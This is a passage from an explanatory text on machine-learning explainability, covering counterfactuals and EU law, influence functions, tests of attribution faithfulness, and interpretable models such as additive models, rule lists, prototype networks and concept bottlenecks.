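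Changing the model's output is also different from changing the real outcome. In the diabetes example, one woman's explanation was that the network would have scored her risk at 0.51 if her insulin level had been 154.3. That is true of the network, but a drug that brought her insulin to that level might not change her risk of diabetes. Wachter and colleagues compare a model's output to a belief, which need not reflect reality. A person who trusts Capricorns would trust someone less on learning that they were born in June, and the birth date correctly explains the loss of trust even though astrology is false.

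A loan applicant's score and likelihood of repaying can change independently. In Lipton's example, an applicant who requests a higher credit limit improves their score without becoming more likely to repay. Another applicant might become a much safer borrower by taking a budgeting course, but a model with no input for the course would give the same score as before.

### What happens when the model changes

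Advice about the future holds only while the model stays the same. Suppose the applicant spends a year reducing debt to 0.43. The original model would now give a total of 0.01 and approve the loan. But if the bank has since retrained the model, and the weight on debt has moved from −3 to −3.5, the total is about −0.2 and the bank refuses the loan again, even though the applicant did what the letter recommended.

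The smallest change is the most likely to fail this way because it stops right at the boundary between refusal and approval. An applicant who had reduced debt to 0.35 would have passed under both models. The bank must therefore balance asking for as little as possible against giving advice that still works after retraining, and it can't do that without some idea of how much its next model will differ. A simpler remedy is for the bank to promise to honor the stated terms for a fixed period.

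### What European law requires

In 2017 Wachter and colleagues argued that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contained no legally binding right to an explanation. They proposed that organizations give counterfactuals anyway, for both favorable and unfavorable decisions, partly because this would reveal little about the model and so protect trade secrets. In 2025, however, the Court of Justice of the EU held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of decisions based solely on automated processing that significantly affect them.

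The case began when a mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her information suggesting that her credit was very good. It refused to disclose more, citing a trade secret. A court-appointed expert thought she should receive the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule for the six months before and after hers.

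The judges held instead that a meaningful explanation must set out the procedure and principles "actually applied", concisely and in plain language. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. But a system's complexity doesn't excuse a company from explaining it.

The ruling also refers to counterfactuals, though not by that name. For profiling of this kind, a national court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far a variation in their data would have led to a different result. This allows a court to accept counterfactuals but does not require anyone to provide them. It is in some tension with the words "actually applied", because a counterfactual shows that the result depended on particular data without describing the procedure. The wording seems to rule out an explanation that is merely plausible, whatever its form.

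A company can no longer refuse access just by claiming a trade secret. It must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The judges also rejected an Austrian provision that, as a rule, denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret.

The EU's AI Act adds a separate right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*. The right covers decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in an annex to the Act, if the decisions have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR right, it doesn't require the decision to be fully automated, so it can apply when a bank employee makes the final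 decision based on a score. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from a federation of consumer organizations, interprets this to mean that Article 86 doesn't apply where the GDPR right does.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives August 2, 2026 as the day the Act became generally applicable, and Article 86 is not among the provisions that the EU postponed this summer. But the amending law published by the Council of the EU (2026) delays the rules on which systems count as high-risk, to December 2, 2027 for the systems in the annex. Article 86 therefore formally applies now, but people probably can't make much use of it before then. Even after that date, the Act will cover high-risk systems already on the market only if their design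 changes significantly, with a separate deadline of August 2, 2030 for those intended for public authorities.

It is also unclear how much an Article 86 explanation must contain. BEUC wants it to cover which data the system used and how, in enough detail for people to recognize a breach of the Act, such as biased data or a lack of human oversight. A counterfactual about one person's debt would rarely reveal either.

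### Tracing an output to the training data

A developer who finds a wrong output may want to know which training examples caused it. The direct test is to remove an example, retrain the model and compare the outputs, but that takes a complete training run for each example. *Influence functions*, a technique from statistics, estimate how the output would change without retraining. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought them to modern machine learning.

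Suppose training has found weights θ that minimize the average loss L over n examples. If we remove an example z, the loss on a test case t changes by approximately:

(1/n) × ∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on the training example, which shows how training on that example would change each weight. ∇L(t) shows how the loss on the test case changes with each weight. H is the *Hessian*, a table of second derivatives that records how sharply the average loss curves in every direction. A positive result means that removing z would increase the loss on the test case, so z was helpful.

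The inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, converts the push from removing a training example into a movement of the weights, much as dividing a force by a spring's stiffness gives the distance the spring stretches. The same push hardly moves the weights where the loss curves sharply, because the other examples hold them in place, but moves them a long way where the loss is nearly flat.

For example, suppose a model has a single weight, θ, which is the number of late payments it predicts for every customer. The three customers in the training data had 2, 4 and 9 late payments. With the loss ½(θ − y)², the best prediction is the average, 5. The gradient for the third customer is 5 − 9 = −4 and the Hessian is 1, so the formula gives an estimated change of −4/3 from removing this customer, which would lower the prediction to about 3.7. The true prediction without that customer is 3, the average of 2 and 4. The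 estimate is poor because one customer in three is a large share of the data. With 1,000 customers and the same gradient, the estimated change would be −0.004 and the true change −0.004004.

A large network's Hessian is too big to store or invert, because it has one entry for every pair of weights. For a model with a billion weights, that is 10¹⁸ entries. Training also usually stops before it reaches an exact minimum, and the loss may be flat or curve downward in some directions, which makes the inverse undefined or misleading. Researchers therefore replace the Hessian with something simpler and add a small constant to the curvature to keep the calculation stable. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) studied language models with up to 52 billion weights by treating each layer separately and approximating its curvature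 with two much smaller tables.

They found that influence was spread over many training passages, so typical outputs did not seem to come from memorizing a handful of texts. In smaller models, the most influential passages often just shared words with the output, while in larger ones they were more often related to it in theme, sometimes across languages. One surprising weakness was that a passage had almost no influence if it mentioned the same two things as the prompt and its completion but in the opposite order.

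### Checking influence against retraining

These findings depend on how accurate the estimates are. Koh and Liang compared theirs with actual retraining and found an almost exact match for a simple linear classifier and a correlation of 0.86 for a small image network. Estimates did less well in later tests on deeper networks. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, found that the estimates often match retraining poorly but closely match the effect of continuing to train the existing network with less weight on the example and a penalty for moving far from its current state. Grosse and colleagues checked their approximation against this second quantity, so their results describe how the finished model would respond to a small adjustment and may not describe the model that would have existed without the passage.

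Retraining is a difficult standard to test against because two runs on identical data produce different networks if they start from different random weights, and that variation can easily hide the effect of one example. Researchers get a clearer signal by removing many examples at once, retraining repeatedly, and checking whether the summed influences predict the outputs. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) report in *MAGIC* that earlier methods' predictions often correlate only weakly with the actual results of retraining. Their method fixes the random choices and differentiates through the entire training process instead of only its end point. Its predictions came close to the results of retraining, including for language models that they trained further on a small data set. Each output requires a calculation on the scale of a training run, so the method is impractical for explaining many outputs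 of a very large model.

Repeating the initial training of a large language model many times is impractical, so researchers use checks that need less computation. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, searched a training set of about 160 billion tokens for passages that influenced an 8-billion-weight model's answers to factual questions. They then trained the model a little more on those passages to see whether the right answer became more probable. Passages chosen by influence raised that probability more than passages from an ordinary keyword search, but the keyword search was better at finding passages that stated the fact. Influential passages therefore don't necessarily support the answer, and a user who wants evidence for it may be better off with a search engine.

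Influence does little to help the refused applicant, who can't change the records of earlier customers and probably couldn't see them for privacy reasons. The network also doesn't look up those customers when it assesses a new application, unlike a prototype network, which looks up its stored examples. Influence is more useful to the developer, who can find and correct an influential example with the wrong label.

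## How faithful post-hoc explanations are

Researchers can check an influence estimate by removing the relevant training examples and retraining the model, but there is no equally obvious way to check attribution scores or surrogates. Some critics think post-hoc explanations can't be faithful, because a simple account of a complicated model is bound to be wrong.

### Must a simple explanation be wrong?

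In the best-known version of this argument, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) writes that "explanations must be wrong". An explanation that matched the model on every input would be equivalent to the model, so people could use it instead. A simpler explanation must therefore differ from the model somewhere. A surrogate that agrees with the model on 90% of inputs is wrong on the other 10%, and people can't rely on it if they can't tell which group their case is in.

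This argument applies to a surrogate meant to stand in for the whole model, but not to narrower claims. The statement "The bank would have approved this application with a debt of 0.42" is far simpler than the model but can still be exactly true, because it makes no claim about other applicants.

Rudin's second complaint is harder to answer. Like an extracted rule, a surrogate may agree with a model almost everywhere and still rely on inputs that the model doesn't use. Most models that predict whether released prisoners will be arrested again use age and criminal history but not race. Both are correlated with race in the data, so a surrogate could imitate such a model fairly well with the rule "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black". Rudin thinks the news organization ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, a commercial program used in US parole and bail decisions.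 ProPublica fitted a linear model that depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin would call such surrogates "summaries of predictions", which seems fair for many of them.

Some philosophers reply that science also explains things with models known to be false. The ideal gas law treats gas particles as if they never interacted, yet it helps people understand how pressure, volume and temperature are related. A false simplification of this kind is called an *idealization*, and LIME's description of a network as a weighted sum may be one too.

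Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, examines what makes an idealization successful. The ideal gas law can ignore interactions between particles because they make almost no difference at low pressure and high temperature. Physicists can confirm this by adding correction terms and seeing how little each one contributes. They also know that the law fails at high pressure, where they use a different equation. The Dutch health institute's 2021 model of nitrogen pollution was less successful. To save computation, it assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms traveled much farther. This assumption attributed too much of the pollution to farms and was later dropped.

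The reply shows that a falsehood doesn't automatically disqualify an explanation, but it works only if people know where the simplification fails. We know this for our function f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), where the gradient (1, 1) describes f correctly as long as x₁ + x₂ is above 1. Nobody knows such a boundary for a large network. Sullivan suggests testing an explanation by removing the inputs it treats as irrelevant, in every combination, and checking that the decision stays the same. She knew of no experiment that did exactly this, but concluded from other evidence that LIME and SHAP often fail as idealizations. In one comparison she cites, even the best method only approached 85% agreement with the model.

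An explanation can also be faithful but useless. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) gives the example of gradients for a function made of flat steps, such as a decision tree. The gradient is zero almost everywhere, so the explanation is correct, but a refused applicant learns nothing from it about the decision.

### Deleting the important inputs

The most common tests of faithfulness measure how a model's output changes when researchers delete some of its inputs. *Comprehensiveness* is how far the output falls when they remove the inputs that an explanation selects, and a large fall suggests that the explanation is faithful. *Sufficiency* is how far it falls when they keep only those inputs, so here a small fall suggests faithfulness.

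These two measures can favor opposite explanations. Suppose a bank's network adds 0.6 to an applicant's refusal score for high debt, late payments or both, and another 0.4 for a recent change of job. An applicant with all three has a score of 1. One explanation cites only the debt, and another only the new job:

| Explanation | Fall when the input is removed | Fall when only that input remains |
|---|---|---|
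| High debt | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 |
| New job | 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 | 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 |

The new job ranks higher on comprehensiveness because the late payments keep the score up when the debt is removed, but the debt ranks higher on sufficiency. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that such reversals can occur between any two of three standard measures. These are comprehensiveness, sufficiency and *infidelity*, which is the average squared error when the explanation's scores are used to predict the effect of changes to the input. A developer's choice of measure may therefore determine which explanation ranks highest.

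Some measures favor certain methods by construction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that every method that satisfies the completeness axiom trivially passes a test of whether the scores add up to the change in the output. Integrated gradients and Shapley values would pass even if they divided the total badly.

Deletion tests also assume that a model's response to a damaged input shows how it handled the intact one. A photograph with thousands of missing pixels may be unlike anything in the training data, and the output may change for that reason alone. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore sets two conditions for faithfulness. The scores must predict the effects of a stated family of changes to within a stated tolerance, and training must have prepared the model for changes of that kind. An ordinary image classifier trained only on intact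 images fails the second condition regardless of its scores.

The result also depends on what replaces the deleted pixels. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that this choice strongly affects how attribution methods rank in both deletion tests and insertion tests, which add pixels back. For example, if deleted pixels are turned black, a method gets no credit for finding an important pixel that was already black.

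### Retraining without them

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced ROAR (Remove And Retrain), a test designed to address the problem of unfamiliar inputs. Researchers remove the highest-scored pixels from every image, train a new network on the altered images, and measure its accuracy. They do this five times for each method and level of removal because training involves chance. The new network has trained on images with missing pixels, so if it is less accurate than the original, the missing pixels probably contained useful information.

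Some popular methods did badly. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Accuracy didn't fall until 70% of the pixels were removed with integrated gradients and two other methods, but it fell much sooner with Grad-CAM.

This may reflect the nature of images more than the quality of the methods. Neighboring pixels usually contain similar information, so a new network can often fill in scattered gaps, but it can't recover a whole region. The 2021 study found that smoothing its own method's maps improved their results, although smoothing adds no information about the network. The 2026 workshop version of *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR and a related test are persistently biased toward blurry maps.

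A more basic limitation is that ROAR tests a different network from the one that needs explaining. In the earlier example, the network uses only debt, and high debt and late payments always occur together in the data. An explanation that gives all the credit to debt is correct. But if researchers remove debt and retrain, the new network can use late payments and be just as accurate, so ROAR would count the correct explanation as a failure. The 2018 benchmark paper acknowledges that when inputs are fully redundant, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed. ROAR is better suited to finding which inputs carry information about the answer than which ones a particular network used.

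### Randomizing the weights

An explanation of what a network has learned should change if the network loses what it learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this on several image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). In one large classifier, Inception v3, they replaced the trained weights with random ones in 17 stages, starting at the output and working back to the input. At each stage they compared the new saliency maps with the originals.

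Maps made with plain gradients or Grad-CAM changed when layers were randomized. Maps from *guided backpropagation*, a variant that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, did not change however many layers were random. Neither did maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM's coarse map by the guided one. Both kinds of map looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without using a trained model.

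Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. After several stages of randomization, people could still make out the bird from the original photograph, because the method multiplies gradients by the image, and a picture of a bird multiplied by random numbers still looks somewhat like a bird. But the signs of the scores were scrambled, and the correlation between the old and new signed scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

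In a second experiment, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 0 might have the label 7. The networks memorized more than 95% of these labels but did no better than chance on new images. For an image of a 0, guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the digit, and a reader could easily have taken the resulting map for a sensible explanation. Rudin describes a similar problem with a photograph of a dog. The maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same, so they don't explain why the network chose one label rather than the other.

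For a while, researchers used this randomization test to decide which methods to discard. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) showed that the test can reward noise and penalize faithful maps. A map of pure noise scores very well because it changes every time, and gradients in deep networks are often noisy. A faithful map, meanwhile, should sometimes stay partly the same. If a network's lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the upper layers can't use it, whatever their weights, so the map should give the lake low scores both before and after the upper layers are randomized. When Binder and colleagues instead tested methods by covering regions of images with blurred patches, guided backpropagation did better than plain gradients and integrated gradients, though it had done worse than both in the randomization test.

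Researchers still run modified versions of the check. *Playing the network backward* (2026) uses two measures of similarity but leaves out a third, SSIM, because of the problems Binder and colleagues found. There is good reason to suspect a map that stays the same when every weight is random, but one that changes completely isn't necessarily faithful, since it may be noise.

### Tests with a known cause

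Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by building a task in which they know what the model must use. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) put two objects in each image, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. A good map should highlight whichever object determines the label. The maps from plain gradients and guided backpropagation did this, and they looked different from those of a random network. Guided backpropagation had failed the 2018 check, so that failure may have depended partly on the task.

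*Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) trains language models on text in which neither the choice of words nor their position indicates the correct class. If an explanation method still consistently gives certain words or positions high scores, the bias probably comes from the method.

These tests assume that the network learned the task as its designers intended, but reasoning shortcuts show that it may not have. The tests also tend to be easy, because an object on one side of an image is much simpler to highlight than a sepia tint or a combination of several words. A method that passes may therefore still fail on a real model.

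A more direct approach is to change something inside an existing model and see whether the scores predicted the effect. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) did this for 116 internal features, patterns of activations that seem to stand for something. SHAP's scores gave some indication of how much each feature mattered when researchers altered it, with a correlation of about 0.26 to 0.28. They gave almost no indication of whether a feature pushed the output up or down, with a correlation close to zero. The weights of a simple linear model did better on direction, with a correlation of 0.41.

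### When methods disagree

People who use these methods at work often get conflicting explanations of the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had run into disagreements between methods. One had seen two methods give different explanations of the same loan refusal. Bankruptcy counted toward the refusal in one explanation and against it in the other.

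Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four data sets, with a range of models. The extent of the disagreement varied a great deal:

- On news articles, most pairs of methods placed fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position.
- On photographs divided into large patches, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90.
- For individual pixels in photographs, the rank correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, was 0.001.

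Some of this disagreement reflects differences in what the methods measure, rather than error. On data about defendants and loan applicants, plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but the two pairs, which measure different quantities, disagreed with each other. The disagreement becomes a problem when someone asks for "the most important inputs" without saying which quantity they mean.

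Few users seem to know how to deal with conflicting explanations. In a separate survey, Krishna and colleagues showed people pairs of explanations that disagreed and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favorite method, or didn't know what to do.

Agreement between explanation methods would not prove them right either, since they may share a fault. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different methods agree more in explaining them, but leaves open which method is correct. That might help developers, but an auditor would still need a separate test of faithfulness.

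Explanations from a single method can also disagree when a network is retrained. If high debt and late payments nearly always occur together, one training run may produce a network that relies on debt, and another an equally accurate network that relies on late payments. A ranking of the inputs must then change between the networks, be wrong about one of them, or leave the two inputs unordered. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a general version of this result, checked in Lean, which shows that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when inputs are strongly correlated. "Complete" here means that the ranking orders every pair of inputs, which is unrelated to the completeness axiom.

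### What the impossibility theorem rules out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a stronger result about using integrated gradients, SHAP and similar methods to answer questions about what a model would do if one input changed, such as whether a higher income would raise an applicant's score.

A model with a single input is enough to show the idea. Suppose the input is income, the baseline is 0 and the applicant has an income of 1. Completeness requires the score to equal f(1) − f(0). Now compare two models:

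Model A: f(x) = x
Model B: f(x) = 1.5x up to x = 0.8, and 2 − x after that

Models A and B both give 0 at the baseline and 1 for the applicant, so income gets a score of 1 in each. But a slightly higher income raises model A's output and lowers model B's, and no one could see that difference from the score.

The full theorem has four conditions:

1. The method is complete, and also linear in the following sense: if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input's score depends only on its own function.
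2. The input can vary over some range around the case in question, and the baseline lies at least partly outside the range that the user is asking about.
3. The possible models include ones that behave in either way near the case and have a simple bent shape elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.
4. The user has only the scores to go on, and wants a guarantee that holds for every possible model.

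Let p be the lowest probability that the user correctly says a higher income would help, taken over all models in which it would. Let q be the lowest probability that the user correctly says it wouldn't help, taken over all models in which it wouldn't. By the theorem, p + q can't be more than 1. A coin toss already reaches this limit, since it makes p and q both 1/2. The same limit applies to judging whether the model responds to an input at all, so a score of zero for race doesn't prove that the model ignores it.

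The fourth condition is the easiest to object to, because it demands a guarantee for every possible model, and networks trained on real data may be better behaved than model B. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image data sets, and varied one input at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data sets, but no method did well on images. The image test was harsh because it concerned single pixels, and few people need to know what one pixel does.

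The theorem still allows reliable conclusions in several cases. All these methods describe a linear model correctly. Gradients are reliable for small enough changes, because they don't depend on a distant baseline. Anyone who can run the model can also change the input and see how the output changes. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs this takes, assuming a limit on how steeply the output can change. In their example, a user wants to know whether changing an input by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. For one input, their formula gives a 92% chance of detecting such an effect after five runs. For ten inputs that vary together, such as the pixels of a watermark, it takes roughly 20,000 runs.

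### Questions that scores can answer

Shanklin and colleagues argue that calling an explanation "faithful" is incomplete until someone specifies what the explanation claims, which comparisons bear on that claim, and how to combine the results. They examine the notices that US lenders must send when they refuse credit, which must give the "principal reasons". One US bank has proposed choosing the reasons by their average Shapley values. Shanklin and colleagues found that the purpose of the notices justifies some of that procedure's choices but leaves others open.

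Post-hoc scores are defensible for questions that match what they calculate. Gradients suit questions about very small changes, and occlusion suits questions about replacing one input with a stated value. Integrated gradients and Shapley values can divide the difference in the model's output between an applicant and a named reference case, as long as everyone understands that the division follows a convention and doesn't predict what changing an input would do. A developer can also use almost any score as a hint about where to look, then test it by altering the input.

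It is much harder to defend using a positive score as advice to raise an input, or a low score as evidence that a model doesn't discriminate. Developers can also build models whose post-hoc explanations mislead, which gives auditors another reason not to accept a bank's scores without access to the model. For a refused applicant, the bank can usually give a counterfactual instead, which is simpler.

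## Models built to be readable

A bank can use a model that is *interpretable by design*, meaning that people can follow its calculation, instead of explaining an opaque model afterwards. The calculation is the explanation, so there is no separate explanation that could misdescribe it. Rudin recommends such models for all high-stakes decisions. But the restrictions that make a model readable may also make it less accurate, and some models that look readable turn out not to be.

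### Additive models and the asthma case

A single weighted sum is easy to read but rigid, because an extra unit of debt always has the same effect. A *generalized additive model* replaces each weight with a curve:

g(expected outcome) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Training finds the shape of each curve, and the function g converts the outcome, such as a probability, to the scale on which the curves add up. People can read the whole model as a series of graphs, one per input. Some versions add terms for pairs of inputs, which appear as heat maps. A single heat map could represent exactly the toy loan network from the first section, where the effect of income depended on debt.

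In the 2015 paper *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, about 11% of whom had died. The model used 46 inputs and 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs of inputs. Its graph for age rises from −0.25 for patients under 50 to about 0.35 for those 85 and over. If these values are log-odds, the usual scale for yes-or-no outcomes, the difference of 0.6 multiplies the odds of death by about 1.8, ignoring the pairs that involve age.

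The graph for asthma showed that patients who had it were less likely to die. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home could have withheld the care that was keeping these patients alive.

Researchers had already found this pattern in a project in the 1990s. Neural networks were their most accurate models, but the researchers considered the networks too risky to use on patients. A rule-based system revealed the asthma problem, and the researchers inferred that the networks must have learned it too. They knew several ways to correct a network for asthma, but they worried that it might have learned similar patterns that nobody had noticed, for instance about pregnant women.

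With an additive model, doctors can delete the asthma term or redraw its graph. They can also check the other graphs for similar problems. Those graphs showed a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which Caruana and colleagues suspect has the same cause. Someone with medical knowledge has to recognize these problems, because the graph looks the same whether asthma or intensive care protects people.

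In a 2022 talk, Caruana pointed out that the unedited model is the right one for health insurers and needs repair only before doctors use it to choose treatments. Insurers want to know what will happen to patients who receive the usual care. Measuring accuracy on past records can't reveal the fault, because the pattern behind it is really in those records. Removing the pattern would probably make the model slightly less accurate on them.

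### Short rule lists

A rule list is a series of if-then rules that apply in order. A program called CORELS learns such lists from data. It looks for the list that minimizes:

(share of training cases it gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

If λ is 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Rudin gives this list, which CORELS learned from Florida data, for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years:

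1. If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offenses, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offenses, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Trying every possible list would take far too long, so CORELS rules out most of them by proving they can't be the best. It found this one in under a minute. A defendant's lawyer can see at once that the list predicts arrest for every 19-year-old man, whatever his record, and can object.

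The list is about as accurate as the commercial program COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. If each has a 1% chance of a typing error, about 73% of forms will contain at least one. This comparison is a good argument against COMPAS but only a weak one against neural networks, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and Rudin thinks it would be readable if its owner published it.

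### Prototype networks

These methods suit data in which every column means something. An additive model of a photograph would have a curve for each pixel, and the curves would tell people nothing. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced an image classifier called ProtoPNet that compares parts of a photograph with parts of its training photographs. It identifies a bird's species in four steps:

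1. A convolutional network converts the photograph into a 7 by 7 grid of patches, each described by a list of numbers.
2. The model measures the squared distance d between each patch and each *prototype*, which is a stored list of the same length. Each of the 200 species has ten prototypes.
3. It converts each distance into a similarity, log((d + 1)/(d + ε)), where ε is a small constant, and keeps the highest similarity for each prototype.
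4. It computes a score for each species as a weighted sum of these similarities.

During training, the procedure replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training photograph of the same species, so people can look at it.

In one example, the head of a clay-colored sparrow had a similarity of 3.954 to a prototype from its own species and 1.447 to one from a Brewer's sparrow. Training starts with a weight of 1 for a species' own prototypes and −0.5 for all the others. If these were the only two prototypes, the scores with the starting weights would be:

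clay-colored sparrow: 3.954 − 0.5 × 1.447 = 3.23
Brewer's sparrow: 1.447 − 0.5 × 3.954 = −0.53

The explanation "this looks like that" is faithful in that the model computes its answer from these similarities. But a high similarity means only that two lists of numbers are close, and an opaque network produced both lists, so people may see no resemblance. *HIVE* (2021) compared people's similarity ratings with those of ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree, and found a correlation of only 0.06. It found no significant relationship for ProtoPNet either.

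*This looks like what?*, a survey of 53 papers on such models (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), describes several other problems. A match doesn't show whether the color, the shape or the texture was similar. One partial remedy is to change the bird's color in the photograph and see whether the prototype still matches. Another problem is that the highlighted patch may not be the part of the image that produced the match. Some prototypes show the background instead of the object, and a new training run can produce different prototypes.

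### Concept bottlenecks

A *concept bottleneck model* uses named concepts instead of pictures. Its first part estimates concepts that people have chosen, and its second part computes the answer from those concepts alone. For example, suppose a bank's network reads an applicant's bank statements and estimates three concepts on a scale from 0 to 1: unstable income (0.9), high debt (0.3) and late payments (0.2). The second part is a weighted sum, which it converts into a risk of default:

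z = 3 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.2 − 2 = 1.5
risk = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) = 0.82

The bank refuses anyone whose risk is above 0.5. An employee checks the statements and sees that the applicant is a teacher whose school pays no salary in the summer. The income is the same every year, so the employee changes "unstable income" from 0.9 to 0:

z = 3 × 0 + 2 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.2 − 2 = −1.2
risk = 0.23

The bank now approves the loan. If the employee had instead set "high debt" to 0, the risk would have been 0.71 and the bank would still have refused, so the debt estimate didn't determine the decision. Editing a concept changes the model's output, whereas editing a heat map has no effect on the network it describes. However, the explanation doesn't show why the first part of the model classified the income as unstable, and a logic program fed by a network has the same limitation.

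Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested this design on knee x-rays and photographs of birds. For the x-rays, the model estimated ten concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrow joint space, and used them to grade arthritis on a four-level scale. Correcting two concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. The corrections came from labels already in the data, so the experiment doesn't show how well doctors would do working with the model. Because doctors would also have limited time, *Measuring What Matters* (2026), which proposes artificial test data for these models, limits the number of corrections per case.

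### When a concept score contains more than the concept

Corrections sometimes made the answers worse, as with an x-ray model that Koh and colleagues had trained to put accurate grades far ahead of accurate concepts. Its concept scores no longer quite matched the concepts they were named after.

"Concept Bottleneck Models" compares three ways to train a network whose first part scores named concepts and whose second part uses those scores to give the final answer. The *independent* version trains the second part on the true concept labels. The *sequential* version trains it on the first part's estimates. The *joint* version trains both parts together, so the first part can adjust its concept scores to improve the final answer. In identifying bird species, these versions had error rates of 24.0%, 24.3% and 19.9%, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. Some of the joint version's advantage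 may come from *leakage*, in which concept scores carry information unrelated to the concepts they are named after.

Leakage could occur in the loan model if gambling helped predict default but nobody had included it as a concept. Training might then set "late payments" to 0.1 for applicants who don't gamble and 0.4 for those who do. Both scores are below 0.5, so anyone reading them would conclude that there were no late payments, and a test of concept accuracy would count both as correct. But with a weight of 5, the difference adds 1.5 to z for the gamblers, and the explanation would attribute that increase to late payments instead of gambling.

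Models that take their concepts from a system connecting images with text can be accurate even when those concepts are meaningless. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) replaced sensible concepts with random strings of letters such as "hboxpfschan". The model still recognized more than 85% of images from 100 categories, and it did equally well with terms from Roman law. This happens because the model's two parts are equivalent to one weighted sum. If the first computes the concepts as W₁x and the second computes the answer as W₂(W₁x), the answer is (W₂W₁)x. With enough concepts, training can make this sum almost anything, whatever the concepts are called.

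Tapli and colleagues added a threshold to the first part so that the two steps no longer collapse into one. Accuracy with random strings as concepts then fell by about 25 points. This is an improvement, but accuracy was still about 60%, where guessing would give 1%. Developers should therefore run this test on any concept model, since sensible concept names prove very little.

### The cost of labeling concepts

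Training a concept bottleneck normally requires people to label the concepts in every example. Li and Huai (2026) say in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* that the expert knowledge and labor this takes have limited the use of such models. Labeling adds the least work where experts already examine each case, as radiologists do. The available labels for the birds were unreliable, so Koh and colleagues gave every bird the attributes recorded for most birds of its species. A photograph could therefore have the label "black wings" even if the wings in it weren't black.

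Language models can supply labels, but the number of queries grows quickly with the number of texts and concepts. One data set in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) had 560,000 texts and 476 concepts, which would have required about 267 million queries. Sun and colleagues instead used a smaller model to measure how similar each text was to each concept's name, which took about 1.6 hours.

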